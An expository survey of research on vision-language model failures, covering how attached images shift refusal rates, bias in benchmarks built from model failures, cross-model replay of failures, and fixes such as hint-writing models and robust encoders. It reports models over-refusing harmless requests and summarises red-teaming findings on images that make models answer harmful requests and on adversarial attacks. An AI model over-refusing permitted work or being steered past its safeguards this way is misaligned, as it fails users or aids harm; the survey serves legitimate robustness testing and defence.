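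These percentages depend heavily on how one counts refusals. Yin and colleagues looked for typical refusal phrases at the start of an answer. When they used an AI judge instead, the refusal rate with an image was 81% to 95% rather than 11% to 32%, and the average gain from subtracting the shift fell from 41 points to 8. They also kept only prompts that the model had refused as text, so adding an image could only lower the refusal rate, and a model that had become stricter overall would still have looked less strict.

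It is possible to reconcile a common shift with opposite effects. Let w be the direction in which a particular model's refusals increase, and Δh the change that the image makes to its hidden state. To a first approximation,

change in refusal signal = w · Δh

Δh can be large and consistent in every model, while the product is positive in one and negative in another. This fits the interventions, in which subtracting the image's shift made LLaVA-1.5-7B refuse more and Qwen3-VL-8B refuse less. On this reading, an image moves the hidden state in a consistent way in all the models, but towards "safe" in only some of them. Even the broader claim of a consistent shift doesn't explain Kimi-VL and the Mixed version of LLaVA, where the refusal signal barely moved.

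The idea that images make it harder for a model to tell safe requests from unsafe ones also has limited support. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the separation measure d′ fell clearly in 8 of 22 settings, rose in 3 and did not clearly change in 11. But Zou and colleagues mostly used pictures related to the request, which may confuse a model more than a blank canvas does.

Yin and colleagues also found that the directions in LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were almost unrelated, with cosines of at most 0.04, and that neither model's direction restored refusals in the other. They take this as a sign that the shift is specific to each model, but they tested only this pair, on 20 prompts.

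Two models could work in the same way even if their hidden-state directions are unrelated. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains why with two imaginary networks that give the same output for every input but store their hidden states differently. One computes g(h(x)). The other stores R·h(x), where R is a rotation, and undoes the rotation before applying g. Altering the input has the same effect on both networks, but adding a vector v to both hidden states does not, because undoing the rotation turns v into R⁻¹v in the second network, which may point in an unrelated direction. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B have separately trained language models, so there was little reason to expect their hidden-state coordinates to match.

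Comparing each model's shift with its own refusal direction avoids this problem. Yin and colleagues did this too, and the shift pointed partly towards compliance in all five models, with an average cosine of 0.35. They treat the 15 combinations of model and layer as independent, which makes agreement by chance look extremely unlikely. If only the five models are independent, all five would point towards compliance by chance about one time in 32. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which was not among the five, the canvas moved the refusal signal in the opposite direction.

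## What differing failures mean for robustness tests

Two models can share an encoder or a language model and still fail on different inputs, so a tester can't assume that one model will fail on the same inputs as another. This matters most when the tester builds a test set from one model's failures and uses it to compare models.

### A test built from one model's failures

In the earlier example, two models each fail on 200 of 1,000 questions and share 100 of those failures. Both are 80% accurate. If a tester keeps only the 200 questions that model A failed, A scores 0% on the new test and B scores 50%. The new test also omits the 100 questions that only B fails. A test built from B's failures reverses the ranking.

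Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this selection problem on text models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used an algorithm called AFLite to remove the questions in four English datasets that were easy for a chosen model, the adversary, and did this with each of 18 adversaries. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of random subsets of the questions. It then drops the questions that enough of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest.

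Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for almost every model. On the MNLI dataset, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the models' ranking changed with the adversary. A model that shared its pretrained base with the adversary usually fell several places and never rose.

Some of the reshuffling was probably due to chance, because scores on the hardest sets were so close that a few questions could move a model several places. The filter also favoured questions where human annotators had disagreed about the correct label.

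Multimodal benchmarks can have the same problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 2,500 expert questions, about 14% of which need an image. A question went to human review only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done worse on average than random guessing. On the finished test, GPT-4o still answered 2.7% correctly and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers, so some of the original failures must have been chance errors.

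The filter also depended on the models available at the time. *FUSE* (2026) reports 52.1% single-attempt accuracy on 649 of the questions, but it excluded questions that no collected response had answered correctly.

Selecting questions that models fail also collects defective ones, because a wrong answer key makes every model appear to fail. A failure common to all models may therefore not reflect a shared weakness. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 text-only physics questions from the exam and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical reference answers. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 VLMs on 23,250 items from 18 existing benchmarks. All 12 failed on 695 items, and human reviewers found that 27.8% of these had a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question or a scoring problem.

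Selecting test questions that models handle safely can cause the opposite bias. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety test for Japanese text models, kept a harmful question only if at least two of five model families refused it. GPT models, one of the five families, later averaged 8.75 for safety, compared with about 6.2 for three models that weren't used in the filtering. *JMedEthicBench* attributes the gap mainly to the strength of the GPT and Claude models. That may be right, but the comparison can't rule out that the filter gave GPT models an advantage.

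One safeguard is to keep a model out of the filtering. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) does this with LLaVA-OneVision in a study of questions about traffic videos. If the held-out model does much better on the filtered questions than comparable models used as filters, the filtering has probably selected for the filter models' weaknesses.

### Replaying each model's failures on the others

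A cross-model replay measures how far failures found on one model carry over to another. It has five steps:

1. Search for failures on each model separately, starting from the same pool of items and allowing the same number of attempts.
2. Save the exact inputs, and check that each change has left the correct answer the same.
3. Run every saved input on every model, including the model it came from, and run the unaltered version too.
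4. For each target model, set aside the items that it gets wrong without the change. These are baseline errors.
5. Run the unaltered version of the remaining items again. Any new errors are random flips, and their rate has to come off the result.

For failures found on a source model s and replayed on a target model t,

excess(s → t) = (share failed with the change) − (share failed on a repeat without it)

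Both shares cover only the items that t first answered correctly without the change.

In the invented table below, each search produced 100 inputs. Each cell shows how many of those inputs the target failed, followed by the excess failure rate after both corrections.

| Inputs found on | Run on A | Run on B | Run on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 → 80% | 44 → 25% | 49 → 5% |
| B | 68 → 55% | 85 → 80% | 52 → 10% |
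| C | 28 → 5% | 32 → 10% | 90 → 80% |

Model C failed on 49 of the 100 inputs found on A, but it had already failed 40 of them without the change. Of the other 60, it failed 9 (15%) with the change and 6 (10%) when the tester repeated the unaltered version. The difference of three items, or 5 percentage points, could easily be chance. C appears to share more of A's failures than B does in the raw counts, but fewer in the corrected figures.

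The diagonal shows how many failures recur on the model where the search found them. Model A failed again on 85 of its own 100 inputs, so the other 15 may have been chance errors. Low values on the diagonal would mean the search had mostly collected chance errors. But the diagonal is a poor way to compare how easy the models are to break, because each search kept only inputs that its own model failed. That comparison requires knowing how many attempts each search took.

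Each row shows how useful one model's failures are for testing the others. B's inputs work fairly well on A but hardly at all on C. Transfer between two models can also depend on the direction, since B's inputs cause an excess of 55% on A, while A's cause only 25% on B. Perhaps the search on A found weaknesses specific to A. A single overlap figure for the pair would not show this difference.

The columns show that testing a model only on inputs borrowed from other models can miss its failures. Inputs from A and B make C look robust, with excess failure rates of 5% and 10%, but a search on C itself found many inputs that reliably make it fail.

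Published studies usually fill in only part of such a table. In *FuzzingRL*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write questions about photographs that Qwen2.5-VL-32B would get wrong. After four rounds of training the question-writing model, Qwen's accuracy had fallen from 86.6% to 65.5%. The researchers then gave one set of the generated questions to five other VLMs, whose failure rates ranged from 16.1% (GPT-4o) to 32.6% (LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B). People answered all of the questions correctly.

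Xu and colleagues report that these questions were harder for the five models than questions from an untrained generator, but we can't calculate how much harder without each model's error rate on the untrained generator's questions. The paper also gives two failure rates for GPT-4o on the trained generator's questions, 16.1% and 34.5%, so this row of the table is only a rough guide.

The same study shows that a search can become too specialised to its target. Failures on the target kept rising with more training, but failures on three other models levelled off or fell after about the fourth round. A tester who wants reusable questions should therefore stop earlier than one who wants to find as many of the target's failures as possible. Xu and colleagues chose the fourth round because the other models failed most often at that point. This choice may slightly inflate the transfer results if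 the final comparison includes the same models.

*RedDiffuser* (2025) shows why a text-only baseline matters. It took combinations of pictures and harmful text that had produced unsafe output from LLaVA and replayed them on two other models. On one of them, Gemini-1.5-flash, the text alone was often enough to cause unsafe output. A raw count of unsafe outputs would have overstated the effect of the pictures by including failures that the text caused.

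Robustness tests can also compare kinds of failure instead of replaying individual inputs. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) maps the failures of five text models onto a grid of behaviours, and the overlap between two models' maps ranges from 0.48 to 0.69. But one cell can cover many prompts, so two models could share a cell even if no single prompt worked on both.

### Failures that need both a changed image and changed text

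A replay compares models, but similar controls can show which part of an input caused a failure. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) presents a tool that tests each item in four forms: the original, one with only the image changed, one with only the text changed, and one with both changed. The tool attributes a failure to the combined changes only if the model answers the first three forms correctly and the fourth incorrectly, and the correct answer is the same for all four.

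In one of their examples, the question "What color are the donuts?" becomes "Which color do these donuts have?", and the shading in the photograph shifts a little. The model answers "brown" to the original and to each change alone, but "yellow" to both changes together. Separate tests of images and text would have missed this failure.

VLTest changes a picture by converting it into a 32-by-32 grid of codes, replacing the most common codes with others and converting the grid back into a picture. This conversion can itself alter small details, so the tool also converts the original picture to codes and back. That way, the four forms differ only in the deliberate changes.

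Changing an input can also change its correct answer. VLTest therefore uses another model, Llama-4-Maverick, to check whether the altered item keeps its answer before giving it the tested model's output. Llama-4-Maverick then judges whether that output is wrong. Human labellers agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures reported by the main version of VLTest, depending on the task and type of failure.

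This check removes many suspected failures. If a share r of the suspected failures is real, counting all of them overstates the true number by a fraction of 1/r − 1. The ranges below cover six combinations of task and model.

| What changed | Share of suspected failures confirmed | Overstatement without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 86.3% to 91.6% | 9% to 16% |
| Text only | 77.0% to 86.8% | 15% to 30% |
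| Both | 75.0% to 83.0% | 20% to 33% |

Most of the rejected cases were inputs whose correct answer had changed. In 8.3% of the suspected joint failures, neither change altered the correct answer alone, but the two together did, so testers have to check the combined input. Counting every suspected failure also overstates the total more when a tool makes its changes less carefully. On a subset of three models, it would have inflated the total by 23% with VLTest's filters and by 39% without them.

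A joint failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model has special difficulty combining images and text. Each change may simply weaken the correct answer a little. Let m be the model's preference for the correct answer over the wrong one that it finally gives. If the two effects just add up,

predicted m(both) = m(image changed) + m(text changed) − m(original)

Suppose m is 3 for the original and 1 after either change alone. If the effects simply add, m after both changes is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so we would expect a failure. If m were 2 after each change alone, the same sum would give +1, and a failure would point to an interaction between the changes. Duan and colleagues could do this calculation for 84,768 joint failures, and only 16.5% were interactions.

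Duan and colleagues also ran VLTest on four general-purpose models (two sizes of Qwen3-VL, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and found between 112 and 250 attributed joint failures per 1,000 combined inputs. They warn against ranking models by these rates, because they tested each model only on items it could already answer. When they repeated the starting items on the two commercial models, 2.3% to 4.7% gave varying outputs. That is only one or two items in each set, so the true rate of random variation is quite uncertain.

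### Which tests to reuse and which to search for again

Testers can reuse changes that aren't tailored to a particular model, such as a white canvas, a fixed level of blur or a picture of typed text. Because every model receives the same input, testers can compare failures item by item. They can't assume that one model's result will hold for another, since the same canvas can make one model stricter and another looser. Testers can also reuse ordinary questions that many models often get wrong. Hou and colleagues argue that because VLMs share many errors, one model trained to write hints can help several of them, and the same reasoning supports using a common set of difficult questions.

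Testers need to run a new search on each model for optimised images and tailored corruptions. An attack image that works on one model and fails on another is weak evidence that the second is robust, because a search on the second might well succeed. The same applies to a new version of a model, since even modest further training removed most of the effect of some jailbreak images. Retesting inputs that caused earlier failures still shows whether an update fixed a known problem, but a model that now handles them correctly may have new weaknesses.

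Tools can automate much of this work. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a question writer trained to look for weak points in any VLM the tester chooses. Weissl and colleagues' tool searches images and prompts separately. Testers who use such a tool should also report the two sets of results separately, because two models with the same total may need different fixes.

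A safety test for a VLM should include requests with an image attached, even if the requests never mention one, because a refusal rate measured on text alone may not hold once a user attaches a picture. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a blank image takes no effort to make, and it contains nothing for a harmful-image filter to detect.

A robustness test may need more than one kind of image. The blank canvas clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of the 22 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, but at least one of their three image conditions did so in 20. Some of the extra three could be chance, because three comparisons give more opportunities for a false positive than one. A reasonable minimum is to send each request in four versions: as text alone, with a blank image, with an ordinary photograph, and with filler text that uses about as many tokens as the image. The filler helps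 show whether the extra length alone could explain a change.

The test also needs both harmless and harmful requests, with failures counted separately for each. A model that newly refuses 100 harmless requests frustrates ordinary users, while one that newly answers 100 harmful requests may help someone do harm. A combined count would be the same for both models, even though a more cautious refusal policy would fix only the second.

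Other tasks also need separate counts for each type of failure. A model that misplaces boxes may need better vision, while one that returns malformed output may need only better formatting. Duan and colleagues sorted 180 joint failures by type and found 34 errors involving quantities, counts or the scope of a statement. An overall failure rate would not show that 26 of these came from a single task, in which models judged statements about pairs of photographs.

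### The case for a fixed common benchmark

Searching for each model's failures separately is a good way to find weaknesses but a poor way to rank models, because every model ends up with a different test. With a fixed benchmark, all models answer the same questions, so differences in their scores can't come from differences in the questions. A fixed benchmark also lets researchers calculate how much the models' failures overlap and track progress over time.

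*MMGist* suggests that careful filtering need not distort such a benchmark much. Yuan and colleagues removed questions that models could often answer without the image, questions that nearly all models got right, and defective questions, which left 7,262 of 23,250 items. The old and new rankings of 27 VLMs had a correlation of 0.98, and 25 of the models moved by at most two places. Some agreement was inevitable because the smaller test is part of the larger one.

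Yuan and colleagues used five VLMs to decide which questions were answerable without an image, and the filtering did not put those models at much of a disadvantage either. On the paper's figures, their scores fell by an average of 20.8 points after all the filtering, compared with 20.3 points for all 27 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell four places in the ranking, but two of the other filter models rose. The filters used averages over several models, which probably reduced the influence of any one model's weaknesses.

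Removing questions that don't need the image is particularly useful for robustness tests. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the five models averaged 66.7% accuracy without seeing the diagrams. Blurring an image can hardly make a model fail a question it can answer without the image, so a blur test on such questions would make models look more robust than they are.

Even a fixed benchmark reflects a choice of questions. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) studies questions that ask whether an object is present in a picture containing things usually found with it. When few of these questions are misleading, the models' ranking depends mostly on their ordinary error rates. When many are, it depends more on how heavily each model relies on the surrounding objects. Two benchmarks can therefore rank the same models differently even if neither contains a mistake.

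Benchmarks also become easier as models improve. Nearly half of the original items in *MMGist* had an average accuracy above 90% across the 12 models, and Yuan and colleagues suggest repeating the filtering with newer models. Scores on each new version would be harder to compare with older scores, unless it kept some unchanged questions that every generation of models had answered.

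## Whether a fix for one model helps another

Developers fixing one model's failures would prefer a fix that also works for other models. They can reuse a method, by giving every model the same instruction or retraining every model in the same way. They can also reuse a repaired part, such as a vision encoder, a correction vector or a small model that writes hints. Retraining changes each model's own weights, so the result can suit that model, but the training has to be repeated for every model. A reused part takes less work to add, but it has to work with a model it wasn't made for.

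### Telling a model that the image may be irrelevant

The easiest fix to apply is an extra sentence in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues found that VLMs overrate hard-to-picture words when shown matching photographs, and tried telling the model that the image may be irrelevant and that it should rate the word alone. They tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows how the instruction changed the average distance between the model's ratings and human ratings.

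| Words | With ImageNet photos | With Wikimedia photos |
|---|---|---|
| Low-imagery | 0.37 lower | 0.29 lower |
| High-imagery | 0.03 lower | No change |
| Abstract | 0.10 lower | 0.06 lower |
| Concrete | 0.24 higher | 0.23 higher |

It makes sense that the instruction to disregard the photograph worsened ratings of concrete words, because the photographs had been making those ratings more accurate. Qwen2.5-VL rated concrete words 1.01 points too low on average with no image, but only 0.61 points too low with a matching ImageNet photograph.

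The researchers also tried four other wordings and concluded that the gains were robust for the most vulnerable words. The gains held on average, but only two of the five wordings clearly reduced the error on low-imagery words. Two others made little difference or slightly increased it, and the fifth increased it by 0.17 to 0.20. All five worsened the ratings of concrete words.

Several of the other VLMs also improved with the original instruction, most consistently on low-imagery words, but the result varied with the model and the kind of word. Some of this variation is to be expected even if every model follows the instruction. If the instruction made each model behave exactly as if it had no image, LLaVA 1.5's error on low-imagery words would fall from 3.07 to 2.03, but Pixtral's would barely change, from 2.67 to 2.68.

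### Transcribing the picture first

When a question comes as a picture of text, an obvious remedy is to have the model transcribe it before answering. van Sprang and colleagues tested this on questions that the models could read correctly. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the models:

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM-Symbolic | Equation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
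| GPT-5-mini | +1.2 | +1.1 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Phi-4 | +2.2 | +9.0 | +6.2 | −4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −0.3 | +0.2 | +9.1 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −3.5 | −2.5 | +0.4 | +10.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | −13.1 | −12.8 | −3.4 | −1.3 |

The test had 150 equation puzzles, so the smallest changes in the last column amount to one or two puzzles. The larger changes are harder to dismiss. Qwen2.5-VL-32B recovered most of the 12 points it had lost when the equations were shown as pictures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got worse.

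DeepSeek-VL2-Small scored 54.9% on MMLU with typed questions and 51.2% with pictures of them, so matching its typed score would have added less than 4 points. When the model transcribed the question before answering, its score fell to about 38%. The extra task itself seems to have interfered with the answer.

Sun and colleagues had much more success with a similar remedy on Qwen3-VL-8B, but they gave the model its own transcript as a new typed question. The other study's instruction seems to have left the picture in the input, which may be one reason its results were weaker.

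### A small model that writes hints for larger ones

Hou and colleagues built a part that other models can reuse without any change to their weights. It is a small VLM that looks at a question before the target model does and writes a short hint about what to check. They trained it in five steps:

1. They asked Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5 Nano each training question three times, and kept the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong.
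2. For each wrong answer, GPT-5 wrote a hint. It had the picture, the question, the correct answer and the model's mistaken reasoning. GPT-5 then checked the hint in a separate editing step, to remove anything that gave the answer away.
3. The model that had failed tried again with the hint. If it was still wrong, GPT-5 revised the hint, for up to three rounds. The researchers also collected hints that left right answers right.
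4. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B to produce the successful hints from the picture, the question and the name of the target model, without the correct answer.
5. They then let it practise by writing eight hints per question and having the target answer with each. A hint earned 1 for repairing an error, 0 for preserving a right answer, −0.5 for leaving an error in place and −1 for spoiling a right answer.

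In use, the small model adds one to three short pieces of advice to the start of the prompt, and the target model answers once. In one example, a photograph shows three people in a vehicle with fire department markings. Claude 4.5 Haiku called them firefighters. When advised to check whether they wore uniforms and helmets or casual summer clothes, it correctly answered "visitors".

The table shows accuracy without and with hints on two tests, A-OKVQA and RealWorldQA. The hint writer trained on other questions from A-OKVQA, but on none from RealWorldQA, which consists mostly of driving scenes.

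| Target model | Used to train the hint writer | A-OKVQA | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Yes | 78.3% → 84.3% | 62.7% → 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Yes | 82.9% → 90.6% | 65.1% → 76.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Yes | 84.4% → 88.1% | 70.1% → 75.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | No | 91.0% → 91.6% | 76.9% → 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 91.9% → 92.1% | 76.8% → 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 90.2% → 91.1% | 77.2% → 83.4% |
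| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | No | 85.3% → 87.6% | Not reported |
| Nova Pro | No | 83.8% → 85.0% | Not reported |
| Inkling-Small | No | 70.4% → 85.9% | 67.0% → 73.4% |

Every model improved, but some gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Among the six models not used in training, only Grok 4 Fast Reasoning and Inkling-Small improved clearly on A-OKVQA. On RealWorldQA, all of those tested except Claude 4.5 Opus improved clearly.

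The small gains on A-OKVQA don't mean that the hints stopped working. If B is a model's accuracy without hints, R the share of its errors that the hints repair and H the share of its right answers that they spoil, then

change in accuracy = (1 − B)R − BH

Gemini 2.5 Flash was already right 91.9% of the time without the hints. The hints corrected 28.0% of its errors but made 2.3% of its right answers wrong, so its accuracy rose by less than 0.2 percentage points. Because the model started with about 11 times as many right answers as errors, making 1% of the right answers wrong cancels the gain from correcting about 11% of the errors.

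The researchers gave the larger Claude, Gemini and GPT models the same hints written for the smaller model from the same company. With the hints written for GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5.2 gained 6.2 points on RealWorldQA.

The gains depend on the hint being specific to the picture. When the small model wrote its hint from a different picture, the benefit disappeared for all three models used in training. A fixed instruction to inspect the relevant regions of the picture did not replace the hints, since it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy on A-OKVQA by 2.6 points but lowered Claude 4.5 Haiku's by 2.0.

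Part of Inkling-Small's large gain may reflect help from a more accurate model rather than shared weaknesses. The hint writer answered 77.6% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly on its own, compared with 70.4% for Inkling-Small. That explanation doesn't apply to GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash on RealWorldQA, because both were about 10 points more accurate than the hint writer before receiving hints.

### Retraining each model against irrelevant input

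Cai and colleagues changed the models themselves by training each one on questions it could answer from the text or the image alone. Each question appeared both in its original form and with a distraction in the other input, such as the unrelated photographs and misleading text from their tests. The training also included questions that need both text and image.

The method has two further parts. During training, an algorithm looks for small changes to the embeddings of the irrelevant channel that make the right answer less likely, and the model learns to answer correctly despite them. A consistency penalty also discourages the model from changing its answer probabilities when the irrelevant input changes. The full training objective is

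L = L_answer + L_adversarial + λ · L_consistency

L_answer measures errors on the original and altered examples, L_adversarial measures errors under the optimised changes, and λ is the weight of the consistency penalty. The researchers left the vision encoders unchanged and retrained each model's connector and language model.

They then took app screenshots they had not used in training and attached them to unrelated science questions. Each cell gives accuracy without and with the screenshot.

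| Test and model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.4% → 50.2% | 81.8% → 81.2% |
| OpenBookQA, InstructBLIP-7B | 50.9% → 40.0% | 79.0% → 77.8% |
| OpenBookQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9% → 69.3% | 90.9% → 90.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.4% → 51.8% | 62.8% → 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge, InstructBLIP-7B | 33.7% → 36.5% | 57.6% → 57.0% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.6% → 79.6% | 84.1% → 82.6% |

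On OpenBookQA, the recipe nearly removed the effect of the screenshot in all three models. The models were also trained on questions from that dataset, which probably explains much of their higher accuracy without the screenshot. ARC-Challenge is a fairer test because it was not used in training. On that dataset, the recipe reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's drop from 6.0 points to 1.5, but it also lowered the model's accuracy without the screenshot by 1.5 points. The other two models had little or no drop on ARC-Challenge before training.

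Some models needed more of the training method than others. When misleading text accompanied pictures from Caltech-101, an object-recognition test, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 57.4% and InstructBLIP-7B 17.5%. Training on altered examples alone raised LLaVA to 98.6% but InstructBLIP only to 56.1%. Adding the consistency penalty raised InstructBLIP to 98.4%. A developer who had tested only LLaVA might have dropped the penalty as unnecessary.

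After the retraining, average accuracy on three tests of ordinary questions about pictures rose by 3.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 3.0 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.7 for InstructBLIP-13B.

### Vision encoders that resist attack

Adversarial training protects a model against optimised images by computing new ones throughout training and teaching the model to handle them. With θ for the model's parameters, it looks for

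the θ that minimises the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Adversarial training repeatedly finds the most damaging perturbation within a size limit and adjusts the model to reduce that damage. Developers can train an encoder this way and then put it into a finished VLM, but the VLM's language model and connector were trained on the old encoder's output, so the new encoder has to produce vectors they can still use.

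*Robust CLIP* (2024) describes FARE, an encoder that stays close enough to the original CLIP to replace it without retraining the rest of the model. On one measure of how far an attack moves the encoder's output, the average was 903.8 for the original and 81.9 for FARE. On unaltered images, FARE's output differed from the original's by 47.6 on the same scale. When the researchers swapped FARE into LLaVA-1.5-13B, the model performed much closer to its level with the original CLIP than it did with an earlier robust encoder. They tested this larger model only on unaltered images, so the result doesn't show whether FARE protects it from attacks.

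FARE's robustness reduces its accuracy on clean images. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the layers of a standard CLIP with FARE's, one after another. In one test, the standard CLIP classified no images correctly under attack. Replacing only its first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, raised its accuracy to 55.0%, and replacing the next attention module as well raised it to 80.7%. These experiments led to a method that was, on average over 16 image-classification tests, 10.8% more accurate than FARE on clean images and 4.4% more accurate under attack.

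Later layers added little protection and reduced accuracy on clean images. They also reduced accuracy under attack on a dataset that FARE had not trained on. The method therefore keeps the original weights, blurs the image slightly and adds a fixed vector near the start of the encoder. Developers can take this vector from an existing robust model, compute it from a white image, or optimise it on about 2,000 images. Nie and colleagues report that the method also makes LLaVA and Qwen-VL more robust. A vector from one encoder would probably not work in a separately trained one, because their internal coordinates differ.

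Keeping a new encoder close to CLIP makes it easy to swap in, but *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports that it also limits the protection. The researchers instead trained LLaVA with encoders that had been adversarially trained on very large sets of images and captions. Under strong attacks, these models beat the ones with swapped-in encoders by 11.7% on visual questions and by 28 points on CIDEr, which scores captions by comparing them with human-written ones. Size may explain part of the advantage. In *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), which makes a similar comparison, the large robust encoders have 632 million and 1 billion parameters, while the original CLIP encoder, on which the swapped-in ones are based, has 304 million.

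The 2026 study also gives the clearest case of a training method that helps one model and harms another. Adversarial training of the whole VLM improved a LLaVA that already had a robust encoder by a further 4.3% on visual question answering under attack. The same kind of training made a LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder worse on both clean and attacked images.

A defence that needs much less computation worked on models without robust encoders. Applying strong random transformations to each image just before the model processed it raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. The attacker in this test had full access to the model but did not know about the transformations. An attacker who knew about them could try to optimise an image that still works after being transformed.

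### When a shared reason for failure is enough

A fix can carry over even if two models fail on different items. Suppose models A and B each miscount the objects in 100 pictures, with no picture in common. A list of corrected answers for A's pictures would not help B, but advice to count again could help both. The hint writer works this way, producing new advice for each question. The models it was trained on share only about half of their failures, yet it still helped models it was not trained on.

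It is less clear how much of that help depended on shared failures. Hou and colleagues give overall repair rates for five of the six new models, but a direct test would compare the repair rate on questions the training models also got wrong with the rate on questions only the new model got wrong. If the rates were similar, it would matter little for this kind of fix whether the models fail on the same questions.

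Even when two models fail for the same reason, a fix can harm one more than the other. On VCR, a test that uses film stills, text hints corrected 34.4% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's errors and only 23.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's. But they also made 16.0% of Claude's right answers wrong, compared with 5.7% of Gemini's, so Gemini's accuracy rose more, by 5.4 percentage points against Claude's 3.3. Claude 4.5 Haiku seems unusually sensitive to added text. Giving it another model's suggested answers lowered its accuracy on A-OKVQA, even though those answers were more accurate than its own.

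Any part of a fix that is reused in another model also has to fit that model's internals. Yin and colleagues' correction vectors did not transfer between LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, even though both models had the same kind of failure. A vector computed separately for each model could still reduce it.

Refusals are harder to fix, because a blank image makes some models stricter and others more permissive. Telling every model to be more cautious whenever an image is attached would make the stricter ones worse. Cai and colleagues' consistency penalty might avoid this, since it pulls each model back towards the answer it gives without the distraction, but they tested it on questions with a correct answer, not on refusals. Even if it worked on refusals, the penalty alone would preserve any mistakes the model makes on plain text. Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, would at best go back to refusing 40%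 of the harmless requests in Zhang and colleagues' test.
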